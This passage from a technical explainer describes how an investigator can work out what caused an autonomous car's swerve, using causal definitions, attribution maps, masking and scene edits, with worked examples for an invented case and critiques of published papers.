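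The choice of foil also determines what to measure. The relevant measure is the sideways offset for "left rather than straight on", the time of the first leftward plan for "then rather than earlier", and the planned speed for "steered rather than braked". If the car swerves right when the neighbouring car is removed, the neighbour influenced the direction of the swerve but was not needed for the car to leave its line.

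Investigators also have to decide what counts as the same event. Elimelech and colleagues treated two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. They rejected two simpler definitions, one looser and one stricter. If any crash counts, an edit that makes the car hit a different obstacle appears to change nothing. If only the identical trajectory counts, even the tiniest edit produces a new event and no explanation is possible. The 0.30 m threshold serves the same purpose for the invented swerve. With a threshold of 0.59 m, almost anything that nudged the plan would qualify as a cause, so the investigator should fix the threshold before seeing any test results.

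### What counts as a cause of one event

The simplest standard is the but-for test, which Elimelech and colleagues attribute to the philosopher David Lewis. A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. If the car drives straight on once the hole is filled, the hole passes the test.

The but-for test fails under overdetermination, where either of two causes would have been enough. For example, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest, either of which would have burned it down. If one match is removed, the other still burns the forest, so neither match passes the test. Similarly, if the pothole and the neighbouring car would each have produced the invented swerve alone, an investigator who removes one at a time will still see the swerve both times and may wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

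It also fails under pre-emption, where one cause acts before a backup can. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. In a car, the backup could be a safety layer that would have steered the car left half a second later if the policy had not.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but allowed other facts to be changed or held fixed while applying it. In the forest example, if one match is removed first, the other makes the difference. In the bottle example, Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause. Holding actual facts fixed never makes Billy's throw decisive.

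Halpern later revised the definition so that the investigator may hold facts fixed only at their actual values. The two matches together are then the cause, and each is part of it. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified form of this definition. A set of things is a cause if changing only that whole set changes the outcome, and changing any smaller set within it does not.

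This simplified form can handle overdetermination but not pre-emption, because its causal model contains only the objects in the scene and the final outcome. It has no intermediate event to hold fixed, such as whose rock hit the bottle. For a car, the time-stamped outputs of the policy and the safety layer can serve as the intermediate events.

The degree of responsibility quantifies this as 1 divided by the size of the smallest cause that includes the thing in question. If the pothole alone produced the invented swerve, its responsibility is 1/1 = 1. If the pothole and the neighbouring car would each have been enough alone, the investigator has to remove both to stop the swerve, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. If a shadow would also have been enough alone, each of the three has a responsibility of 1/3.

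These numbers are not shares of the 0.60 m, and they need not add up to 1. If the policy swerves only when it detects both a hole and a close neighbour, removing either one stops the swerve, so each has a responsibility of 1.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sufficient explanations from necessary ones. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of things that reproduces the event when everything else is removed. A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal prevents the event. In one of the paper's simulated crashes, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to reproduce the crash, and so were 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone did not prevent the crash, but removing 1 and 3 together did, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. An engineer needs a sufficient explanation to produce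 more examples of a failure and a necessary one to prevent it.

### Searching for the causes

Each of the n objects in a scene can be kept or removed, which gives 2ⁿ combinations, or 32,768 for 15 objects. The King's College London group, working with Moshe Vardi of Rice University, looked for a way to avoid running every combination. Elimelech and colleagues used LiteRacer, a simple simulator in which a neural network steers a car fitted with a laser scanner along a track with circular obstacles. An automated search found 32 scenes in which the car crashed, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles.

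Their guided method first removes random groups of obstacles, rerunning the simulation each time. If the original crash no longer happens, the removed group is a candidate cause. The method discards any candidate that contains a smaller candidate and uses the sizes of the rest to estimate each obstacle's responsibility. It then empties the track and puts the obstacles back in order of responsibility until the same crash happens. The restored obstacles are enough to cause the crash, but some may have played no part, so an optional last step tries every subset to find a smaller set that still causes it.

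The table gives the median number of simulation runs, including the random removals.

| Obstacles on the track | Every combination | Guided, with last step (200 random removals) | Guided, without last step (100 random removals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 | 105 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 | 105 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 | 109 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 | 109 |

With 15 obstacles, the guided search with the last step needed 65% fewer runs than an exhaustive search of every combination, and it found an explanation of the smallest possible size in all 32 crashes, though the method doesn't guarantee this. Without the last step, the guided search was even faster, but the median explanation contained 9.5 obstacles when 3 would have been enough. The saving also depends on the number of random removals. With 100 removals, the guided search with the last step needed 1,261 runs at 15 obstacles, more than the exhaustive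 search.

King's College London advertises a reduction of "orders of magnitude". The paper's figures support that only for the version without the last step, and only if the random removals are left out of the count, which gives 9 runs instead of 1,152. If the random removals are counted, the reduction is about tenfold.

The group published two extensions in October 2026, both adding MetaDrive, a more realistic simulator. In their work on necessary explanations, Yaacov and colleagues tested scenes with 15 to 19 obstacles. The guided search needed fewer runs than the exhaustive one in every setting, but the reduction varied widely. The average fell from 442 runs to 161 on one short, narrow LiteRacer track, and only from 340 to 324 on a MetaDrive curve.

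The other extension moves obstacles as well as removing them. An obstacle's responsibility is 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the original scene and the nearest changed scene that counts as a cause involving that obstacle, so an obstacle has more responsibility if a smaller shift prevents the crash. In an example from Yaacov and colleagues, removing any one of five obstacles prevented the crash, so all five had a responsibility of 1 under the older definition. The new formula gave them 0.36, 0.38, 0.55, 0.66 and 0.90, and the three highest values belonged to the obstacles that were enough to reproduce the crash.

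These methods treat the policy as a black box, so they could work on a proprietary one, provided the investigator can run it in simulation. They also assume that the same scene always produces the same drive, which is another reason to do the replay check first. The experiments used stationary obstacles and crashes. A neighbouring car that reacts to the swerve would be harder to handle. An investigator also can't remove the self-driving car's own motion from the scene as if it were an obstacle.

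The invented swerve has few enough possible causes for the investigator to test every combination. The pothole, the neighbouring car and the shadow can each be kept or removed, which gives eight scenes. Even if each scene needs 200 replays to allow for chance, that is only 1,600 runs of the policy on a short stretch of road.

### The rival explanations

Each row below assumes that one cause acted alone. If the car still swerves when only the hole is filled, and also when only the neighbouring car is removed, the investigator should remove both together before ruling out either.

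| Explanation | What the logs and replays should show | What should happen in later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pothole | The plan moves left only after the hole is detectable, and most replays swerve | The car goes straight with the hole filled and still swerves with the neighbour gone |
| Neighbouring car | The plan moves left only after the neighbour is detectable, and most replays swerve | The car goes straight with the neighbour gone and still swerves with the hole filled |
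| Shadow | The plan moves left only after the shadow is in view, and most replays swerve | The car goes straight with the shadow erased and swerves for a similar shadow on smooth, empty road |
| The car's own motion | The car was already drifting left before the first leftward plan, and most replays swerve | The plan straightens when steady driving replaces the drift in the input, with the hole and the neighbour still there |
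| Safety layer | The policy's plan stays straight and the layer's output moves left | The car goes straight with the layer switched off in simulation |
| Chance | Only a small share of replays swerve | The share stays about the same whichever object the investigator removes |

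## Measuring which parts of the input moved the trajectory

The list of rival explanations contains only causes that somebody thought of. If a strip of fresh tar or a sign on the far kerb caused the hypothetical swerve, no row of the table would fit. An attribution map can reveal such a candidate because it scores every part of the input by its estimated contribution to the output, including the parts nobody suspected.

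The investigator must first choose which output to explain. For the swerve, a sensible choice is y, the planned sideways offset after 2 seconds, which was 0.60 m. A map for the planned speed could look quite different, since a car's brake lights may affect the policy's speed but not its steering.

### What each kind of map computes

The simplest map is the gradient. For each pixel value xᵢ, it gives ∂y/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the offset changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, so the method takes little compute.

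A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss a real cause when the output has levelled off, a problem known as saturation. Suppose the offset depends on how dark the hole looks, d, on a scale from 0 to 1. The offset rises steadily to 0.60 m at d = 0.5 and then stays there. The hole in the invented scene has d = 0.8. Making it slightly darker or lighter doesn't change the offset, so the gradient is zero, even though the car would have driven straight on without the hole.

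Integrated gradients deal with saturation by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline x̄, such as a blank image, to the actual image x:

E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

Here S is the output to explain and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the actual image). In the example, the gradient is 1.2 for the first 62.5% of the path and zero after that, so the average gradient is 0.75. Multiplying this by the change in darkness, 0.8, gives 0.60 m, which is the whole swerve. The result depends on the baseline, and a black image would be an odd way to represent "no hole".

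Several other methods are variations on the gradient. Gradient-times-input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. GradCAM takes the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer (the last layer that still has an image-like layout), which gives a coarser map. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, which makes the map look sharper.

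Attention weights come from inside the network. Some networks compute a relevance score eᵢ for each location in the image and convert the scores into weights that add up to 1:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The network multiplies the features at location i by the weight αᵢ before passing them on. The weight therefore measures how much of that location's information reaches the next stage, which may or may not use it.

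Masking measures how far the trajectory moves when the investigator covers a region of the image and runs the policy again. This applies the report's definition of reliance to that region. The method works on any policy the investigator can run, but it needs at least one run per region, and the investigator has to fill the covered region with something.

### The first maps of driving networks

NVIDIA's PilotNet turned a single front-camera image into a steering command. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) mapped which parts of the image it responded to. They averaged the activations in each of its five convolutional layers, enlarged the average from the top layer to the size of the one below, multiplied the two, and repeated this down to the image. A pixel scores highly only if there is strong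 activity at its location in every layer.

The maps highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of cars and, on a road without markings, the parked cars along its side. They did not highlight a line that was part of a pedestrian crossing. To check the maps, the team shifted the highlighted pixels sideways, with a 30-pixel margin, and left the background in place. Across 200 images, the median change in steering was nearly as large as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

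That is good evidence that the highlighted areas contained most of what PilotNet steered by in ordinary lane-keeping. It is weaker evidence about a rare manoeuvre, because a median over 200 images can hide the few in which the background mattered. The maps also use nothing from the three layers between PilotNet's convolutional layers and its steering command, so they would still highlight parked cars even if those three layers gave the cars no weight.

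In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) combined attention with masking. Their network divided each 80 × 160 pixel image into 200 cells, gave each cell an attention weight and predicted the steering. Attention reduced accuracy little, if at all. On recordings from Comma.ai, the steering error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees, compared with 2.54 for a similar network without attention.

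Kim and Canny then checked whether the bright areas of the attention maps affected the steering prediction. They scattered 500 points over the maps, more densely where attention was high, and grouped them into clusters. They then set the pixels inside each cluster's outline to zero and measured how much worse the prediction became. They removed the clusters that had no effect, which were 62% of those on the Comma.ai data and 58% on a set of highway recordings made with Hyundai. They expected some of this, since an attention network has to process trees and bushes where road signs often appear before it can rule out a sign.

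More than half of the areas that the network attended to had no measurable influence on its steering, so reading the raw attention map as a list of causes would have been misleading. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the paper gives no threshold for what counted as an effect. The program also masked one cluster at a time, so if the left and right lane lines were each enough to steer by, it could have discarded both. A drop in accuracy is also the wrong measure for a mistaken swerve. If a shadow pulled the policy away from the human driver's path, masking the shadow would improve accuracy, and a filter that looks for a drop would discard the cause of the swerve.

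### Keeping and removing regions

Current planners often take in six camera views and produce a whole trajectory. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, published a masking method for them in May 2026. An algorithm cuts all six images into patches of similar colour. The method then scores a set of patches S in two ways, where ŷ is the original trajectory, ŷ(S) is the trajectory when the planner sees only S, and ŷ(V∖S) is the trajectory when it sees everything except S:

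Sufficiency: F_suf(S) = −‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖

Necessity: F_nec(S) = ‖ŷ(V∖S) − ŷ‖

Sufficiency is at most zero, and it reaches zero when the selected patches alone reproduce the plan. Necessity grows as removing those patches moves the plan further from the original. The combined score F(S) is a weighted sum of the two. According to Yang and colleagues, either one alone can mislead, because sufficient patches can be redundant and removing a patch can disturb the plan in a way that explains little.

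Checking every possible set of patches would take far too long, so the method builds one greedily. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the patch that raises F the most. Each patch's attribution is the increase in F from adding it.

The invented swerve shows how this works with three regions: the pothole (P), the neighbouring car (N) and a shadow (H). For simplicity, the distance between two trajectories is the difference in their offsets after 2 seconds, and both weights are 1. All the numbers are invented.

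| Selected set S | Offset with only S | Offset without S | Sufficiency | Necessity | F(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 m | 0.60 m | −0.60 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| P | 0.50 m | 0.45 m | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| N | 0.40 m | 0.50 m | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| H | 0.05 m | 0.60 m | −0.55 | 0.00 | −0.55 |
| P and N | 0.60 m | 0.05 m | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| P and H | 0.50 m | 0.40 m | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
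| P, N and H | 0.60 m | 0.00 m | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The pothole scores highest of the three single regions, so it goes in first, with an attribution of 0.05 − (−0.60) = 0.65. Adding the neighbour raises F by 0.50, while adding the shadow would raise it by only 0.05, so the neighbour goes in next. The shadow goes in last, with an attribution of 0.05.

Masking one region at a time would have given scores of 0.15, 0.10 and 0, and the car would still have moved at least 0.45 m in every case. This is another example of overdetermination. The combined score accounts for it by also measuring how much movement each region can produce alone.

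But it loses another distinction, between cues that are each enough to cause the swerve and cues that are enough only together. Suppose that the pothole and the neighbour would each produce the full 0.60 m alone, or instead that the policy swerves only when it sees both. Each cue gets an attribution of 0.60 in both cases, so the two maps are identical. Yet removing the neighbour changes nothing in the first case and stops the swerve in the second. The separate scores do differ. The pothole has a sufficiency of 0 and a necessity of 0 in the first case, and −0.60 and 0.60 in the second. An investigator should therefore keep both scores as well as the map.

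The distances also have no sign, so a region that pushed the car left and one that held it back would both count as necessary. For a swerve, the direction of each change is also worth recording.

### How well the search works, and whether it predicts bad plans

Greedy search is slow with many patches. Fully ranking 300 would take about 90,000 planner runs, because every candidate at every step needs one run with the selected set alone and one without it. Yang and colleagues save time by ranking groups of neighbouring patches first, then the patches within each group.

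This coarse-to-fine search was compared with RISE, which masks random parts of the image many times, and with EAGLE, a full greedy search. Insertion measures how quickly the original plan returns as the highest-ranked patches are restored, and deletion measures how much of the plan remains as they are removed.

| Planner | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per sample |
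|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 |
| | Coarse-to-fine | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 |
| | EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 |
| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
| | Coarse-to-fine | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |
| | EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |
| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 | 0.252 | 203 |
| | Coarse-to-fine | 0.778 | 0.109 | 174 |
| | EAGLE | 0.836 | 0.082 | 658 |

The paper describes its method as much closer to EAGLE than to RISE. That holds for most of these figures, but on UniAD the method's insertion score is closer to RISE's. Insertion and deletion also use the same kind of masking as the search, so they show that the search finds patches with a large effect under masking but can't reveal a fault in the masking.

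The method takes about three minutes or more per moment of driving, which is too slow for warnings on the road but practical for investigating a single swerve.

Yang and colleagues asked whether the maps could also predict bad plans, based on the idea that a plan relying on very little evidence is fragile. They reduced each map to three numbers. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is low when a few pixels hold most of the attribution. Spatial variance is low when the attribution within each camera view is clustered. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all six cameras contribute equally and 0.83 when one camera has all the attribution.

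The test covered all 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. The first three rows give the rank correlation with trajectory error. The last three give the probability that a plan leading to a collision gets a higher risk score than one that doesn't, where 0.5 is chance.

| | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: three map statistics | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.307 |
| Error: ten facts about the scene, including the car's speed | 0.071 | 0.405 | 0.025 |
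| Error: both together | 0.332 | 0.478 | 0.309 |
| Collision: three map statistics | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| Collision: ten facts about the scene | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.477 |
| Collision: both together | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.772 |

The maps carry some information about risk. The collision figures barely changed on scenes held back from the fitting (0.763 to 0.782), and maps from RISE gave the same signal, but weaker. When the researchers flagged the 10% of held-out samples that looked riskiest, they caught 40% to 42% of the 10% with the largest errors, about four times as many as by chance.

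But a rank correlation of 0.30 is weak, and most of the worst plans went unflagged. On UniAD, the car's speed alone had a correlation of 0.399 with the error, higher than that of all three map statistics combined. The tests were open-loop, so "error" means distance from one human's path. Yang and colleagues warn that the relationship holds across many samples but is not guaranteed for a single one. For the invented swerve, a map concentrated on one spot would be a reason to look more closely but not a sign of a mistake, since the map should also concentrate on the pothole when a policy correctly steers round one.

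### Maps that survive a scrambled network

An attribution map can look convincing even if it depends little on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrawing the map each time. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, describes a variant that shuffles a layer's trained weights instead of drawing new ones.

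Randomising the network's layers changed the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from its combination with GradCAM, hardly changed even when every layer was random. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input fell in between. Both multiply by the input, so the input's shape shows in the map whatever the network does with it. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer correlated at all with the original.

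In a second test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape explained the answer.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls the methods that fail the test "essentially edge detectors". This is a problem for explaining the invented swerve, because a pothole, a tyre and a shadow all have sharp dark rims, and an edge detector would highlight all three without using the policy at all. PilotNet's maps fail part of the test by construction, because scrambling the last three layers could not alter them.

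*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions the test, arguing that features of the task can confound the comparison between a trained and a random network. It reports that Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients do equally well on tasks designed to avoid this. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) agrees with the original result that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to scrambling, but cautions that the choice of randomisation technique matters. These objections make failing the test weaker evidence against a method. Passing it still doesn't show that a map is correct, because the map can depend on the weights and put its highest scores in the wrong place.

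Masking methods have other weaknesses, but they should pass this test easily because each score comes from running the network. *SUNY* (2023), an earlier method that scores necessity and sufficiency for image classifiers, passed in a demonstration on one example image.

### What masks and attention can get wrong

A covered image is unlike anything in the training data. Kim and Canny filled their masks with zeros, which makes a black patch, and a blacked-out pothole may look like a larger pothole. If the car still swerves, the investigator could wrongly conclude that the pothole did not cause the swerve. If the car swerves further, it may be reacting to the patch. Running the policy with several fills, such as plain asphalt, a blur and the average colour, helps to expose this problem, because a score that holds for only one fill is probably caused by that fill.

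Sufficiency tests can mislead more easily than necessity tests because they start with nearly all of the six images blank. The planner may then rely on its other inputs, as VAD-Base largely did when Li and colleagues blanked its cameras. A single patch of sky could then look almost sufficient to produce the trajectory on an ordinary stretch of driving, when the planner was relying on the car's own speed. Researchers should always report the score with all six images blank alongside the other scores. Speed, past motion and the route command also need separate tests, since a map of the camera images cannot show their influence.

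Kim and Canny's filter showed that a driving model can attend to parts of the image that don't affect its output, and this problem may be worse in larger systems. Yang and colleagues point out that in planners with many components, the internal attention may no longer correspond to locations in the image. Even when it does, a cell with an attention weight of 0.7 has no effect if a later layer multiplies its features by zero.

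Regions can also be too coarse. Suppose the neighbouring car is ahead, level with the pothole, with its nearest tyre 1.2 m from the hole. In an image 160 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, each pixel covers about 0.20 m at a distance of 28 m, so the hole and the tyre are 6 pixels apart. Kim and Canny's attention cells are 8 pixels wide, so one bright cell could contain both of the main candidate causes. Finer patches help only if the boundary between two patches falls between the two objects.

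Even a perfectly placed map shows only which part of the image the policy responded to. If the map highlights a pothole, the policy may have responded to a hole, a dark blob or wet asphalt, and a shadow of the same size might have had the same effect. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) makes a similar criticism of Kim and Canny's work, noting that a heat map may not satisfy an engineer who is building the steering system. The map also doesn't show whether the policy responded to protect the wheel or out of a habit learned from the recordings.

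### Sparse features and the SPHINX check

One approach is to build networks whose internal features are easier to locate. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) adds a term to the training objective of TCP, an existing single-camera policy, to encourage its feature maps to respond to different places. In the CARLA simulator, the driving score rose from 53.1 to 61.9, and the policy ran fewer red lights but committed more stop-sign violations.

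The evidence that the new maps explain the driving is weaker. In one simulated town, the highlighted area covered 30% of labelled objects (pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights), up from 9%, but only about 2% of the highlighted area lay on such objects, the same as before. Overlap with labelled objects also measures agreement with what people consider important, so a faithful map of a policy that steered by shadows would show no overlap.

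Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also correlated the amount of highlighting with the steering. The correlations were +0.122 and +0.186 for the new policy's two steering outputs, and −0.223 and −0.060 for the old one's. Squaring them shows that the new maps explain 1.5% of the variation in the first output, and the old maps 5.0%. The paper's table correctly gives this ratio as 0.30, but Mirzaie and Rosenhahn claim in the text that the new maps explain three times as much. For the second output the new maps do explain more, but only 3.5%.

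*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct test. SPHINX is a system that looks for weaknesses in a driving policy, generates simulated scenes that target them and retrains the policy. Its maps show where in the image the policy's most influential internal features are active. To check the maps, the researchers masked the highlighted regions in a sequence of 13 frames and compared the steering with the original. They then masked the same number of randomly placed patches. Masking the highlighted regions clearly changed the steering, while masking the random patches barely changed it.

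The random patches improve on Kim and Canny's filter because they address the worry that any black patch would upset the policy. But the result comes from one sequence, with no repeated random draws and no figure for the size of the effect. Random patches also often land on sky or buildings, where few policies would react to anything. Masking other visible objects, such as a parked car that the map had not highlighted, would be a harder test. Near the eighth keyframe, where the policy steered hardest, masking the highlighted regions made almost no difference. The researchers attribute that turn to the overall geometry of the scene, but the map did not identify what drove it, and sharp manoeuvres are usually the ones that need explaining.

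Do and colleagues conclude that the highlighted regions cause the steering "rather than being incidental correlates". For this sequence, it is reasonable to conclude that something in those regions influenced the policy. The experiment shows that the regions aren't incidental only in the sense that they affect the policy. It doesn't test whether they are relevant to driving. A policy that had learned to swerve at tree shadows would also change course when a mask covered the shadow, but not when masks covered random patches elsewhere.

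Retraining with SPHINX raised the average success rate of DAVE-2, an early NVIDIA steering network, from 22% to 86% in difficult scenes, compared with 58% for the best rival method. Some of the test scenes were generated by SPHINX. The system also used measures of uncertainty, abrupt changes in control and a language model's diagnosis, so the improvement can't be credited to the maps alone.

For the hypothetical swerve, an investigator could draw one map for the frame where the plan first moved left and another for a frame half a second earlier, when the policy still planned to go straight. Anything bright only in the later map is a possible cause. If that turns out to be the strip of tar, the investigator would then remove the tar from the scene, leave the hole and the neighbouring car in place, and check whether the swerve still happens.

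## Changing the scene and running the policy again

In a scene edit, we change something in the recorded scene, for example by removing the tar, and run the same policy again. Unlike a mask, the edit shows the policy the road as it would look without the tar. Scene edits are the central test of what triggered a manoeuvre because they create situations that the recording lacks. The log of the invented swerve contains a pothole and a neighbouring car together, so it can't show what the policy would have planned with only one of them.

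### The procedure

To find out whether the pothole moved the car, an investigator can take these steps:

1. Keep the policy fixed, with the same weights, software version and settings.
2. Keep every other input at its logged value, including the car's speed and past motion, the route command and any map data.
3. Change one element of the scene, for example by filling the pothole.
4. Run the original scene and the edited one the same number of times.
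5. Compare the change in the average planned offset with the variation between runs of the same scene.
6. Make a placebo edit, which uses the same tool on an area of the same size where nothing should matter, and measure how far that moves the plan.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) followed the second step strictly. Their policy receives one front-camera image, the car's past motion and a route command. They changed only the image, so any difference inside the network had to come from the edit. To produce many edits, they used an object detector to list what was in each picture, a vision-language model to propose changes that fitted the scene, and an image editor to make them. For instance, the pipeline added pedestrians only where a crosswalk was visible.

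If a policy picks its trajectory partly at random, the investigator can run the original and edited scenes with the same random seeds and compare the runs in pairs, which removes some of the chance variation. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with three seeds per scene in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. If the policy is deterministic, all runs of one scene are identical, so even a 1 mm change in the trajectory will exceed the spread between runs. The investigator needs to create a meaningful spread by making changes that shouldn't matter, such as varying camera noise or shifting the car's starting position by a few centimetres.

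The placebo edit is needed because the editing tool itself might change the plan. For the pothole, a suitable placebo is painting over a hole-sized patch of plain asphalt at the same distance, where the wheels won't go. If filling the pothole reduces the offset by 0.08 m and the placebo reduces it by 0.01 m, about 0.07 m of the change is due to the pothole, but if the placebo reduces it by 0.07 m, nearly all of the change is due to the tool.

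A placebo for removing the neighbouring car is harder to find, because any other car in view might also matter. One option is to replace the neighbouring car with a different car of the same size in the same position. This requires as much editing as a removal but keeps the reason for moving over. If the offset stays at 0.60 m after the replacement but drops after the removal, the editing tool is unlikely to have caused the drop.

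### Removing one cause, then both

In the invented case, the investigator creates four versions of the scene and runs each 20 times. The standard deviation between runs of the same version is 0.05 m. The table gives the average planned offset to the left for two policies, A and B, either of which could have produced the original swerve.

| Scene | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Pothole and neighbour present | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |
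| Pothole removed | 0.52 m | 0.58 m |
| Neighbour removed | 0.12 m | 0.57 m |
| Both removed | 0.04 m | 0.04 m |

The difference between two of these averages has a standard error of 0.05 × √(2/20) = 0.016 m, so a difference of up to about 0.03 m could easily be due to chance.

For policy A, the investigator can measure the neighbour's effect twice, once with the pothole there and once without it, and take the average:

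Neighbour: ½ [(0.60 − 0.12) + (0.52 − 0.04)] = 0.48 m

Pothole: ½ [(0.60 − 0.52) + (0.12 − 0.04)] = 0.08 m

The interaction is the difference between the pothole's effect when the neighbour is there and its effect when the neighbour is gone:

Interaction: (0.60 − 0.52) − (0.12 − 0.04) = 0

The two effects are additive, so policy A moved mainly because of the neighbouring car. The pothole's effect of 0.08 m is small but probably real, since it is five times its standard error. If the pothole were there but the car were not, the policy would move only 0.12 m to the left, probably not enough to keep the right wheels out of the hole. The 0.04 m that remains with both removed is within the policy's normal range on this road.

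Policy B is a case of overdetermination. Removing only the pothole changes the offset by 0.02 m and removing only the neighbour changes it by 0.03 m, both within the range of chance, so the single removals suggest that neither mattered. Removing both takes away 0.56 m, which shows that either one was enough. The interaction reveals this too:

Interaction: (0.60 − 0.58) − (0.57 − 0.04) = −0.51 m

Average effects are misleading for policy B. The pothole adds 0.02 m when the neighbour is there and 0.53 m when it isn't, so its average effect of 0.275 m is far from both. The neighbour's average effect is 0.285 m, so the averages make it look as if each had contributed about half. When the interaction is large, the investigator should report all four offsets instead of the averages.

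A large positive interaction would mean the policy needs both. If the offsets were 0.60 m with both present and 0.04 m in the other three scenes, the interaction would be +0.56 m. If the car still moved 0.30 m with both removed, something nobody had edited, such as the strip of tar, would have to account for that movement.

The averages could also hide a policy that swerves only occasionally. If 4 of the 20 runs moved 0.60 m and the other 16 went straight, the average would be 0.12 m, the same as for policy A without the neighbour. The standard deviation would be about 0.25 m instead of 0.05 m, which is a reason to check the spread within every version of the scene.

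Published tests often remove only one object at a time. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) does this in the CARLA simulator with PlanT 2.0, a planner that takes a list of objects as input. The paper removes each object in turn, measures how the driving changes, and judges attention-based estimates of relevance against the result. This is a sounder standard than attention itself, but removing one object at a time would miss both causes in a case like policy B.

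### Removing and changing inputs in CARLA

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, applied both removal and editing to DriveInsight, a policy they built at Baidu. DriveInsight uses four cameras and a lidar to build an internal top-down map of the surroundings, called bird's-eye-view (BEV) features. Its planner also receives structured data directly from the simulator: the road map, obstacles, traffic lights and stop signs, a command such as "left", a distant target point, a detailed route with a point every metre, and the car's present and past speed.

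The team set each input to zero in turn and let the policy drive. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, up to a maximum of 100.

| Input set to zero | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.30 | 99.26% |
| Detailed route | 20.64 | 29.03% |
| Target point | 32.64 | 47.47% |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 | 81.60% |
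| BEV features | 51.66 | 80.82% |
| Present speed | 88.61 | 93.36% |
| Past speed | 93.92 | 99.59% |
| Road map | 94.55 | 99.78% |
| Obstacle list | 94.86 | 98.43% |
| Stop signs | 94.91 | 99.25% |
| Command | 96.61 | 99.11% |

The baseline score matches the paper's result on 32 routes of 70 m each. With so few short routes and no reported spread, a difference of about a point is too little evidence to conclude that the command made the driving worse.

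Li, Li and colleagues infer from the last rows that the map, command, stop signs and obstacle list are insignificant for planning. That goes further than the experiment allows, because the BEV features also contain obstacles and road layout, so the policy could lose the map or the obstacle list and still have the information. They suggest this explanation themselves for the map. To find out whether obstacles matter, the team would have had to remove them from the list and the sensor data at the same time.

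In a second set of tests, the researchers changed the content of the inputs while the policy drove. Changing only the detailed route, or only the target point, had little influence on where the car went. When they changed both, the car followed the new directions, even the wrong way along the road or towards its edge. This matches policy B, because either input, if left unchanged, was enough to keep the car on its original course. Yet setting either one to zero had ruined the driving. Removing an input and replacing it with a different value can therefore give opposite impressions of how much it matters, so investigators should state which they did.

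Changing a traffic light from green to red in the structured data made the car brake before the stop line. The camera images still showed a green light, so the policy was following the data entry. When the team fixed the speed input at 0 m/s, the car crept forward as if it were just setting off. With the input at 10 m/s, it accelerated but still steered round obstacles. The team describes these tests in words, without counts, and had tried the method only in simulation.

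These experiments concern driving in general. For a single manoeuvre, an investigator would make the same edits at the moment of the swerve and measure the offset.

### Ways to edit a scene

The best way to edit a scene depends on what the policy takes as input and how closely the edited scene must resemble the original event.

| Method | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
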